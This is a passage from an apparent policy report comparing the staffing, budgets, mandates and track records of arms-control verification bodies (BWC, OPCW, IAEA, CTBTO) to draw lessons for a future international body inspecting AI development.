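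Iran and Russia have raised most of the objections in recent sessions, as Guthrie describes in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), while the great majority of delegations broadly support the draft. Iran wants equal treatment for all seven subjects. Russia's objections have been more procedural. In December 2024 it blocked a proposal for a special conference that could have adopted two other parts of the package early, on scientific advice and assistance. The ministers of the two countries met a week before the August session and promised to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the convention.

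Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many states would pay for four more years of a process that had produced nothing. Some delegates have begun to ask whether the effort should move to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

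### What more staff would change

The convention is an obvious warning for anyone designing an AI body. Four people cannot verify the compliance of 189 states, but the order of events suggests that the small staff is a result of the convention's failure rather than its cause. The parties failed to agree on a verification mandate in 2001, then created a support unit in 2006 and gave it enough staff for the tasks that were left.

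A rough calculation points the same way. Suppose that an analyst needs five working days to go through a confidence-building report properly and compare it with public sources. (The five days are a guess.) Then the 113 reports of the record year would take:

113 × 5 = 565 person-days

Examining the reports would take between two and three people, each working 220 days a year. Governments that spend billions on biodefence could easily afford them. The unit does not examine the reports because governments never gave it that job, and some do not want it to have the job.

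The October 2025 draft would expand the unit from four posts to seven. The three new staff would support the scientific advice, the assistance scheme and other additional duties, but none would carry out inspections. Guthrie's *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) cites estimates that this first phase of strengthening would cost two to three times the current budget, or perhaps $4 million to $6 million a year.

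In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed a lean organisation that would cost about half as much as its chemical weapons counterpart, whose cost the American delegation put at some 82 million euros. Half of that, about 41 million euros, is roughly twenty times what the convention spends now. Although the United States had rejected the protocol in 2001, its proposal included compulsory "familiarisation visits" to biodefence sites and top-security laboratories, meant as a possible substitute for routine verification visits.

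With fifty more people and the same mandate, the unit could translate the reports, train national officials, run a far better database and help most of the 76 missing parties to file. Fuller reports would give other governments' analysts more to compare with their own intelligence. But the unit could not enter a laboratory, take a sample or tell the parties that one of them was lying, so it would still have no chance of detecting a violation at a given site through its own inspections.

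Inspectors did have a mandate in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave a special commission the right to go anywhere in the country. Iraq denied having made biological weapons, but the inspectors traced its imports through foreign suppliers and found that it had bought tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. The admission took four years to obtain, even from a defeated country under sanctions, so the case is a poor guide to what a voluntary treaty would achieve. It is still evidence against the view that a ban on biological weapons is impossible to verify.

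Staff and mandate also affect each other over time. The convention has no standing group of people who have inspected biological sites, and too few recorded trial inspections to settle what a visit can detect. States that doubt verification can cite this lack of evidence, which persists partly because they will not let an organisation collect any. The chairman's draft encourages governments to try out verification measures voluntarily with industry and report what they learn. More staff could help a good deal by organising these trials and keeping the results, which would not require a right of inspection. This might make a mandate easier to negotiate later, but Russia's procedural objections and American worries about secrets do not rest on a shortage of data, so a mandate would still not be certain.

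A mandate without staff is also weak. The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged uses of chemical or biological weapons, under a power separate from the convention, but has no inspectors of his own and must borrow experts from a list that governments supply. Many of the experts in the 2013 Syria investigation came from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which had trained inspectors on its payroll.

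## The chemical weapons organisation, which has a funded inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had experts to lend in 2013 because its members had been paying for an inspectorate since 1997. The organisation, based in The Hague, administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined. The convention bans a whole category of weapon, as the biological treaty does, but it also requires each party to declare certain chemical plants and let inspectors into them. The OPCW employs about 500 people, around 100 of them inspectors.

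### Four years of preparation

Governments signed the convention in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997. In between, the provisional secretariat of a preparatory commission in The Hague wrote the declaration forms and inspection manuals, tested equipment, drafted rules on confidentiality and recruited the first inspectors.

The commission had trouble deciding when to hire, because the convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification and nobody knew when that would be. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, which left six months to finish recruiting and training. The United States, the largest contributor, ratified four days before the convention took effect, and Russia, which had the largest stockpile, ratified about six months after. Even so, inspectors were visiting sites by June 1997, because the commission had done the slow preparations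 while signatories were still ratifying the convention.

### From declaration to report

The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and for ordinary industry. It also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, since a weapons programme could convert some of these plants. The inspection counts below come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

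| Type of site | What it handles | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents such as sarin, with few peaceful uses | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients for weapons that industry uses in modest amounts | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Most other organic chemicals, above a set tonnage | 130 |

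Each government collects figures from its own companies and sends the organisation a declaration every year. The Verification Division compares these declarations. If one country reports exporting 50 tonnes of a listed chemical to another, for instance, the second should report importing about 50 tonnes. The figures often differ, mostly for innocent reasons such as different customs codes, and the division's staff write to both governments to find out why. The division also chooses which plants to inspect. The Inspectorate Division trains the inspectors, looks after their equipment and sends out the teams.

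Suppose the division picks a plant that makes an ingredient for paint, one of the "other" facilities in the table. The government gets at least five days' notice (48 hours for a Schedule 2 plant). It cannot reject an inspector at this stage, because it had to object when the organisation first circulated the inspector's name. A small team flies in, and officials may check its equipment against an approved list. At the plant, managers have up to three hours to explain the site and its safety rules.

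The team then has 24 hours. Its members walk through the plant, compare the reactors, pipes and tanks with the declaration, and read production and shipping records. They mainly check whether the plant makes what its owner declared and whether there is any sign of a Schedule 1 chemical. They would ask about a ventilation system far better than paint ingredients require. The managers may cover control panels or keep visitors out of an area that holds trade secrets, but they must offer another way to settle the inspectors' doubts.

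If doubts remain, the inspectors can ask for a sample and analyse it on site, though they do this in only a small share of industry visits. Their instrument separates the sample into its chemicals and compares each with a library of known substances. In its "blinded" mode, the screen shows only matches with chemicals relevant to the convention, so inspectors can check for a nerve agent without learning the company's recipe. American drug companies had feared that the biological protocol would expose this kind of information. The method needs a list of forbidden substances with recognisable signatures, and inspectors of AI do not yet have an equivalent list for forbidden training runs.

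Within a day of finishing an inspection, the team reviews its preliminary findings with its hosts. It writes a factual report within ten days, the government adds comments, and the director-general receives both within thirty days of the inspection. The director-general asks the government about anything unresolved and takes serious doubts to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The process takes about five weeks from the first notice to the finished report.

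Samples from a disputed site, such as the scene of an alleged attack, need stronger safeguards. The organisation's own laboratory, near The Hague, divides each sample and sends portions to at least two outside laboratories, along with clean samples and deliberately contaminated ones. The outside analysts do not know which is which. About thirty laboratories belong to this network, including some in Russia, China and the United States. To stay in it, they take regular tests that give them about two weeks to identify the chemicals in an unknown sample. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there. A government that rejects a result therefore has to explain why at least two laboratories, often in different countries, made the same mistake.

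The organisation pays for a small laboratory and for the testing system, and national governments pay for most of the rest. It could not afford to build and run thirty laboratories itself. In 2023 the small laboratory moved into a new training and research centre that cost about €34 million, most of it from donors.

### What the budget buys

The OPCW (2025) budgeted €82.9 million for 2026 and €82.0 million for 2027. Verification gets €33.2 million in 2026, or 40% of the total. Most of the rest, €47.5 million, goes on administration, support for meetings, training for member states and other costs. An AI body that budgeted only for inspectors and their travel would therefore leave out the kinds of costs that make up more than half of the OPCW's budget.

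For many years the members approved 241 industry inspections a year. They lowered the target to 200 for 2025, then raised it to 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed the "return to 241" and asked for enough money to carry out the inspections. By March 2026 the director-general was warning that the organisation might not manage even 210, because of rising travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries.

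Dividing the verification budget by the 210 industry inspections gives about €158,000 each, which overstates the cost because the budget also pays for checking declarations and inspecting old weapons from past wars. Inspectors made seven visits between October 2025 and March 2026 to check the destruction of chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China, where about 25,000 of 174,417 declared items remained. They also visited former weapons plants in Russia and Iraq that now do peaceful work.

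Inspectors spend a good deal of their time in training. Over the same five months, 53 inspectors took at least one course and spent a total of 984 working days in training, an average of almost 19 each.

States have declared roughly 5,000 plants that the organisation may inspect, so 210 visits cover about 4% of them in a year. The coverage is uneven by design, with frequent visits to the few Schedule 1 sites and rare ones to the "other" facilities, which number more than 4,000. For those, the 2025 figures give a selection probability of at most:

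130 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 3.3% a year

Inspectors visit an average plant of this type about once every thirty years. If they chose plants at random and each visit had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, a plant that broke the rules for ten years would have about a 15% chance of being caught. In practice, inspectors are more likely to choose plants whose equipment would suit weapons work, so the chance is higher at those plants.

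The convention limits the number of visits, so more money would raise the figure only up to that limit. Each year, a country can receive at most 20 inspections of Schedule 3 plants and "other" facilities combined, or three plus 5% of its declared sites if that is lower. In a country with 1,000 such sites, inspectors could visit at most 2% of them a year, even with an unlimited budget.

Routine industry inspections have not exposed a secret weapons programme in nearly thirty years. This is fairly weak evidence of compliance, because inspecting 3% of plants a year would probably have missed a few violators. It is also plausible that no declared plant has hidden a programme, since a government that wanted nerve agent could make it in a military building and leave that building off the declaration.

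### How members limit the inspectorate

The organisation ran short of money in 2001, four years after it opened, because its budget relied on income that did not arrive in time, including repayments from states that were destroying weapons. Those states must reimburse the full cost of inspecting the destruction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. The secretariat kept its inspectors at the destruction plants and carried out far fewer industry inspections than planned, since those were the easiest to postpone.

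The shortage led to a dispute over who ran the organisation. The United States accused the first director-general, José Bustani of Brazil, of mismanagement, and in April 2002 the members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss him. Bustani said the United States wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get the job back. Whatever the motive, his successors knew that a large contributor could remove a director-general who displeased it.

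Members then kept the budget almost flat for years under a policy called zero nominal growth, in which spending stays the same in euros regardless of inflation. With inflation of 2%, a budget frozen for ten years loses about 18% of its purchasing power. The organisation spent about €75 million in 2010, and the 2026 figure is about a tenth higher, while prices in the euro area have risen by roughly 40%. Some of the decline in real terms made sense, because inspectors no longer have to watch destruction plants around the clock. But inflation reduced the budget's value without members having to decide that the remaining work needed less money.

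Some governments wanted to go further. Uzumcu (2024), director-general from 2010 to 2018, recalled in a Berlin speech that these governments expected a small staff to be enough for industry inspections and training once the stockpiles were gone. He asked a panel to consider the organisation's future and chose Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who had led the UN inspections in Iraq, to chair it. The inspectorate did shrink, from close to 200 people in the 2000s to about half that.

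Staff can normally stay for no more than seven years. The rule prevents a permanent bureaucracy from forming, lets more countries fill posts and brings in people with recent experience. It also means that an inspectorate of 100 has to replace at least 14 people a year, and that inspectors leave when they have become good at the work. The loss is worst for skills that few outsiders have, such as recognising an old chemical shell or investigating an attack in a war zone, so the members have allowed exceptions. An AI body might want a similar limit, since knowledge of AI goes out of date much faster than knowledge of chemical weapons, but it would have to pay for constant recruitment.

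Members have used special funds for needs that the flat budget did not cover. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car beside the organisation's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The organisation set up a fund for cybersecurity and building security that November. In 2021 violent demonstrators got into the building, and the organisation is now spending €6 million on gates, fences and alarms. It blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails over the winter of 2025–26. An AI body whose inspectors held the secrets of AI laboratories would be targeted at least as much, so its first budget should include security.

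The organisation has paid for urgent work partly with money that arrived too late for the inspections and salaries it was supposed to cover. Members' late payments help create a surplus on paper, which was €3.4 million for 2023. Members agreed to put about half of it into the security fund, €438,498 into a new fund for Syria and the rest into the general budget.

The organisation's working capital fund has a target of €8 million to €9 million, enough for five to six weeks of spending at the 2026 rate. In November 2025, 32 members were in arrears. Late payments that year had forced the organisation to draw €3 million from the fund, and it narrowly avoided doing so again. The United States sometimes pays late because its financial year starts in October and the organisation's starts in January.

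The shortfall in 2026 is much larger than the reserve. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported on 23 November that a quarter of the year's budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) put the unpaid sum at about €20 million, which is more than twice the target for the reserve and almost three months of spending. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December while the organisation assessed its situation. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported her warning that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January if the money did not come very soon.

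The American share, the largest, is about 22% of assessed contributions, or €17.6 million. The reserve would have to be twice its present size to cover a full year without that money. Few finance ministries like to leave that much money idle, but with a smaller reserve, one government could halt inspections everywhere by not paying.

### What the inspectorate achieved

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which were also the last that any member had declared. Eight countries had declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of agent, most of it Russian and American. Inspectors lived near the destruction plants, watched the work day and night, counted munitions as they went in and checked that nothing usable came out. The work finished eleven years after the convention's final deadline of 2012. Uzumcu recalled that there was no legal way to extend the deadline,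 so after long and sometimes fierce debates members agreed to let the late countries continue under closer scrutiny.

The chemical weapons organisation's record is the best evidence that a funded inspectorate can verify a ban on weapons, but it worked under favourable conditions. The owners had decided to give up the weapons, declared where they were and paid for the inspections, and shells are easy to count.

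Syria, then in the middle of a civil war, was a harder test. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The Executive Council approved the plan on 27 September. An advance team of inspectors and UN staff reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention formally applied to Syria. By the end of the month Syria had made its declared production equipment unusable, and inspectors had confirmed this at nearly all the sites. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

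No organisation could have recruited and trained that team in four days. Its members were already employed and knew the equipment, the procedures and each other. Governments supplied much of the rest. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals away, an American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and donors paid most of the bill. The inspectorate could be quite small because states with navies wanted the mission to succeed. An AI body might borrow computers and specialists in the same way, if it had its own core staff who knew how to use them.

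### What Syria did not declare

The Syrian declaration was false. Inspectors had strong reasons to think so within a year, because samples, documents and interviews did not fit the government's account. From 2014 the secretariat reported the gaps to members. The gaps eventually numbered 26, and some involved large quantities of chemical agent. Bashar al-Assad's government kept changing its explanations, and its forces went on using chemical weapons. For a decade the organisation knew the declaration was incomplete but could not find out what was missing.

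That changed when rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited the inspectors back. By March 2026 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 locations might have been part of the old programme and would need visits. Its teams had been to 20 and had scanned more than 50,000 pages that the new authorities handed over. Of the 26 gaps, 19 were still open.

Verification can be hard even with a willing host, as a case in Syria shows. In August 2025 experts from the country's old programme told the secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, which might count as chemical weapons. The secretariat asked the Syrian authorities to leave them in place. Both sides postponed the visit because the area was unsafe, and when inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. The next day officials said that somebody had moved them on 24 December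 and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard the inspectors saw parts that may have come from gas cylinders. Syria promised an investigation, and the secretariat reported the matter to all members. Carelessness seems at least as likely as concealment, but the inspectors can no longer examine the cylinders to determine what they contained.

Under Assad, more money would have achieved little because inspectors in Syria could not go where they needed to. Now that they have access, a lack of money limits their work. Members decided that voluntary contributions should pay for most of the Syria mission, and the new special fund of €438,498 comes to about €5,500 for each of the 80 or so places that inspectors had not yet visited. In October, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying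 chemical weapons. According to Deutsch, the organisation may have to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria.

### The inspection nobody has requested

Any member of the convention can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. It may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The Executive Council can stop the inspection as frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host can negotiate over how much of the site the team will see, but must let it in within 108 hours of landing. The team could therefore enter as late as five days after notice, which is long enough to move equipment but perhaps not to remove every chemical trace.

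On paper, this right to demand an inspection is one of the strongest in any treaty. No member has ever used it, even in Syria during the ten years when the country's declaration was plainly incomplete. Yet several governments, especially the United States, have publicly accused others of keeping secret programmes. After the nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and asked the organisation to confirm which poison was used, but did not demand an inspection of any Russian laboratory.

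Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. The accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the site. If inspectors arrived too late or at the wrong building, the accused state could claim that they had cleared it. It could also retaliate with a challenge of its own. Each year without a request makes the first one look more hostile. The right to request an inspection did not deter Assad, though some diplomats argue that its existence deters violations, and it may have done so elsewhere. Inspectors train for challenge inspections and the organisation pays to stay ready for them, so the obstacle is governments' unwillingness to request them.

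The secretariat cannot request an inspection on behalf of member governments. After reports of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war, the director-general told the Council in March 2026 that the secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative" in such a case. An AI body could avoid this limit by letting its own analysts trigger an inspection when the evidence passed an agreed level, though governments may be even less willing to grant that power for data centres than they were for chemical plants.

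### Disputes over the findings

At first the OPCW's investigators could say whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who. A joint team with the UN was responsible for identifying the attackers until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in 2017. Western governments then took the question to the OPCW's conference, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to give the secretariat the task of identifying those responsible. The secretariat's new team has since blamed Assad's forces for a series of attacks.

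The two-thirds rule is a large part of the difference from the biological convention, where one state can block a decision. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with a hard line on Russia, argues in *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024) that Russia and its partners have delayed major decisions but could not stop them. In 2021 Syria became the first member to have its rights suspended. But frequent voting has caused friction. At the 2025 conference a senior Chinese diplomat, Wang Daxue, complained of growing "politicization and division" and of members calling votes where they used to seek consensus (China Daily, 2025). Some governments have also voted against the budget because it paid for the team that names culprits, according to The Trench's *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on ‘Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons’*.

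The fiercest dispute is about Douma, a town near Damascus where 43 people died on 7 April 2018. Investigators reported in 2019 that they had reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical there, probably chlorine. Leaked papers then showed that two former inspectors disagreed. One doubted that the gas cylinders at the scene had fallen from the air, which suggested that somebody had placed them by hand. Russia and Syria said that the attack was staged and that the organisation had suppressed the evidence.

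The organisation's inquiry into the leaks found that one of the two men had never belonged to the investigating team and that the other had left before most of the analysis was done, so neither had seen all the evidence. Fernando Arias, then director-general, stood by the report. In 2023 the team that names culprits published a second investigation, in which it tested the theory of a staged attack against laboratory results, computer models of the cylinders' fall, satellite images and witness statements. The team found nothing to support the theory and concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

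This is a good answer on the facts, but the organisation's handling of the disagreement was harder to defend, because readers of the 2019 report could not tell that anyone inside had objected. An inspectorate that published internal objections and explained why it rejected them would give its opponents less to leak. That would matter for AI, because honest experts disagree about what a test result means far more often than chemists disagree about chlorine.

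The new Syrian government has given investigators access that Assad refused. In January 2026, the organisation reported reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of a Syrian air force unit had dropped at least one cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. The finding came more than nine years after the attack. The new government has its own motive for blaming Assad, but its cooperation at least weakens the complaint that the investigators never went to the scene.

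Arias also responded to doubts about whether international organisations in general are worth their cost. In March 2026 he told the Council that external auditors found the organisation well managed each year and that it had met its 2025 inspection target. He attributed its remaining limits to its members. For example, the secretariat may identify those responsible for chemical attacks only in Syria. In Ukraine it has helped on request and confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that the convention forbids in warfare, but it has no standing mandate to say who used it.

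Findings have changed few governments' votes. The Trench compared the 2018 vote that created the new team with the 2021 vote that suspended Syria, and only two states had moved from no to yes. Votes against fell from 24 to 15, mainly because governments that had voted no in 2018 abstained or stayed away in 2021.

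## What other treaties show about resources and credibility

The Chemical Weapons Convention has more money than the Biological Weapons Convention, a stronger mandate, and voting rules that stop a single state from blocking decisions. Comparing the two cannot show which advantage makes findings credible, because the chemical convention has all three. Comparing more treaties may help, as may studying organisations that gained or lost one advantage while the others stayed the same.

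The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days searching it for lessons about AI. The Centre published the best of their results, which are quick, preliminary analyses.

### Who inspects whom

In most arms control treaties with verification, states inspect each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. A mechanism is one arrangement for checking compliance, and a treaty can contain several. The parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties (95%) and under 53% of those in multilateral treaties. Bodies created by the treaty, such as the OPCW, handle 26% of the multilateral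 mechanisms, and existing outside organisations handle 21%.

Institutional bodies of both kinds account for only 21% of the mechanisms, but for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most between adversaries. They may be right, but 13 cases are few, and there is another possible explanation. Washington and Moscow could inspect each other's bases every year without accusing anyone, so they had less need of a separate procedure for accusations. The data also records what treaties provide for, so a right that no member has ever used, like the chemical convention's challenge inspection, can count as much as one that inspectors use every week.

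*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) uses the same 99 mechanisms but counts 33 treaties. It found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. It also found that all ten clauses in the dataset that forbid interference with national technical means are in bilateral treaties.

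### A score for verification, without a budget

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to measure how intensive each treaty's verification is. They score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2)
- how deep the inspectors' access goes (weight 2)
- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them (weight 1.5)
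- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (weight 1.5)
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- what the treaty provides on national technical means

The last two have lower weights, so the first four make up more than 70% of the score.

| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | Its successor, between the United States and Russia | 56.84 |
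| INF Treaty | American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| JCPOA | Limits on Iran's nuclear programme, agreed in 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

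Treaties on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than treaties on low-risk ones, but there are many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain these exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union each had the incentive and the power to demand thorough checks from the other, a condition Wan and colleagues call political symmetry.

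The explanation is plausible, but the score is a rough guide to what inspectors can detect. It adds up points, whereas verification fails if any one part of it fails. The biological convention gets 18.82 even though it allows no inspections. The Antarctic Treaty gets slightly less, although it lets observers from its leading members enter any station on the continent at any time. New START scores less than two points below START I, despite dropping the permanent monitoring of missile factories that START I had allowed.

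Some of the bilateral treaties' advantage comes from the choice of variables in the score. If only bilateral treaties in the dataset protect national technical means, a variable that rewards such provisions will raise bilateral scores. The sample also contains fewer than 31 independent cases, because the same two governments negotiated the top three treaties and reused much of what they had learned. Users of the team's online tool can change the weights and see how the rankings change, but reweighting does not make related treaties independent of each other.

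The bigger gap on resources is that none of the six variables measures budget or staff, so the score cannot show whether richer inspectorates do better. Adding a variable for spending would be difficult, because states that inspect each other pay for it mostly through their defence ministries, while an organisation like the OPCW publishes its accounts. A high score also does not show how long verification lasts. None of the four top-scoring treaties is still operating, while the biological convention has been in force since 1975.

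### Thirty people at one gate

The INF Treaty shows how many people the most intensive kind of inspection requires. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

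Thirty people in residence all year comes to:

30 × 365 = 10,950 person-days

By comparison, IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,000 days at nuclear facilities around the world in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Monitoring one gate at Votkinsk took more than three-quarters as many days, although that count includes some days when the Americans there were off duty, which makes the IAEA look slightly more efficient than it was. If each inspector could spend 220 days a year at Votkinsk, keeping thirty there would take a staff of about fifty.

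A cheaper option is to keep one guard on duty at each data centre day and night. Each post would need 8,760 hours of work a year, or about five full-time employees, so covering 200 data centres would take about 1,000 people, twice the whole staff of the OPCW.

Stationing inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory was worthwhile because missiles are large and had to leave through the gate. The factory still made a legal missile that looked much like the banned one, so the inspectors needed an X-ray machine as well as visual checks. A trained AI model leaves a data centre through a network cable, so permanent monitoring there would have to rely mostly on instruments, with people visiting to check them.

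The United States and Russia economised on monitoring staff under New START. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that they gave up round-the-clock monitoring because it was expensive and they had come to trust each other more. But Russia stopped allowing inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

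### The IAEA before and after Iraq

The IAEA covers far more sites with far fewer inspector-days for each. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million pays for nuclear verification, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The verification money alone is roughly 95 times the biological convention's total spending. A few years ago, the safeguards department had around 870 staff, of whom about 275 regularly went out to inspect, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards*. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

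These figures come from different years, but they give a fair idea of the proportions:

€171.4 million ÷ 3,000 activities ≈ €57,000 per activity

14,000 days ÷ 275 inspectors ≈ 51 days in the field per inspector

An inspector spends about one working day in four at a nuclear site, and the department employs about two other people for each inspector. The three divisions that inspect states cost €68.6 million, slightly less than the €70.1 million for instruments, laboratories, information analysis and computing. The rest of the budget goes to management, planning and smaller tasks.

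Members have kept the agency's budget at zero nominal growth. The agency had asked for enough to match rising prices, so this amounts to a cut of 3.8% a year. G-77 and China (2026), speaking for a large group of developing countries, pointed out that the draft budget for 2027 repeats the cut. After two such years the budget buys about 7% less than before. The shortfall is worse for equipment. The agency needs €34.2 million of capital investment in 2026, and members' assessed contributions provide €6 million. Inspectors need €3.4 million that year for equipment and preparation at a new Japanese plant that will make reactor fuel containing plutonium, and assessed contributions provide €1 million. The work will be delayed unless donors supply the difference.

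The agency's worst failure had little to do with money. Before 1991 inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and found nothing to object to. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* describes how Iraq was secretly running other plants to make weapons-grade uranium. Some of the hidden work took place at Tuwaitha, in the same complex that inspectors were visiting. One clue was traces of uranium on the clothes of foreigners whom Iraq had held hostage at nuclear sites. After the war, 35 inspectors went in with a special UN commission to find the plants and, where necessary, destroy them.

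More inspectors would not have helped before the war, because they would have gone to the same declared buildings. Under the reforms, inspectors can arrive unannounced if they have grounds for suspicion and ask to see facilities still under construction. They also routinely wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, much like the test on the hostages' clothes. Members had held the agency's regular budget roughly flat in real terms since the mid-1980s and did not raise it substantially until 2003, so most of the improvement came from new rights and methods.

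The new rights do not apply in every state. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspections. The IAEA's board tightened the standard text in 2005, but some states still have the old one. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about those states' compliance, because the old text gives it too little access. A larger budget would not give it more access, which depends on those states signing the revised text.

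### How the IAEA lost access in Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have not been inside the damaged ones since. At the time of the attack, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90% used in weapons. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, so by November 2026 they had missed about seventeen checks.

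For a while Iran still admitted inspectors to undamaged facilities. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped all its field work in the country. Its director general told the board that inspectors had returned in early June to one site, the Bushehr nuclear power station (IAEA, 2026). The UK government wrote in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the agency "cannot draw a safeguards conclusion for 2025" about the material it could not check.

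The IAEA has the staff to inspect Iran's bombed nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments told the agency's board on 19 November that no technical obstacle remained and that inspectors had long been ready to go back. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It promises to resume its obligations when conditions permit.

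Iran has an obvious interest in keeping the uranium's whereabouts uncertain, but its complaint has some merit. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. A government that expects an attack will worry that an inspection report could help the attacker choose targets. The owner of a data centre would have the same worry if it considered the site vital to national defence.

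Undeclared or newly declared sites are harder still to verify. Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began, but they never went. The agency says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

### A network that listens from outside

Signals from a nuclear explosion cross borders, so a body monitoring for explosions depends much less on the suspected country's permission. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide monitoring system. Some stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

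The CTBTO's full monitoring system will have 337 facilities (321 stations and 16 laboratories) in 89 countries. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that 293 stations had been certified by the end of 2025 and eight more were ready for certification. North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts no station, but the CTBTO (2026) reports that the network detected all of the country's declared nuclear tests. It also reports that members receive the location, time and size of a suspected explosion within hours.

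The organisation's budget for 2026 is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million. It reports the total as $139.3 million by counting one euro as one dollar, but at the July 2025 exchange rate the total is closer to $149 million. It employs 325 people, of whom 218 work on verification. The largest group, 103 people, runs the centre in Vienna that processes and analyses the data.

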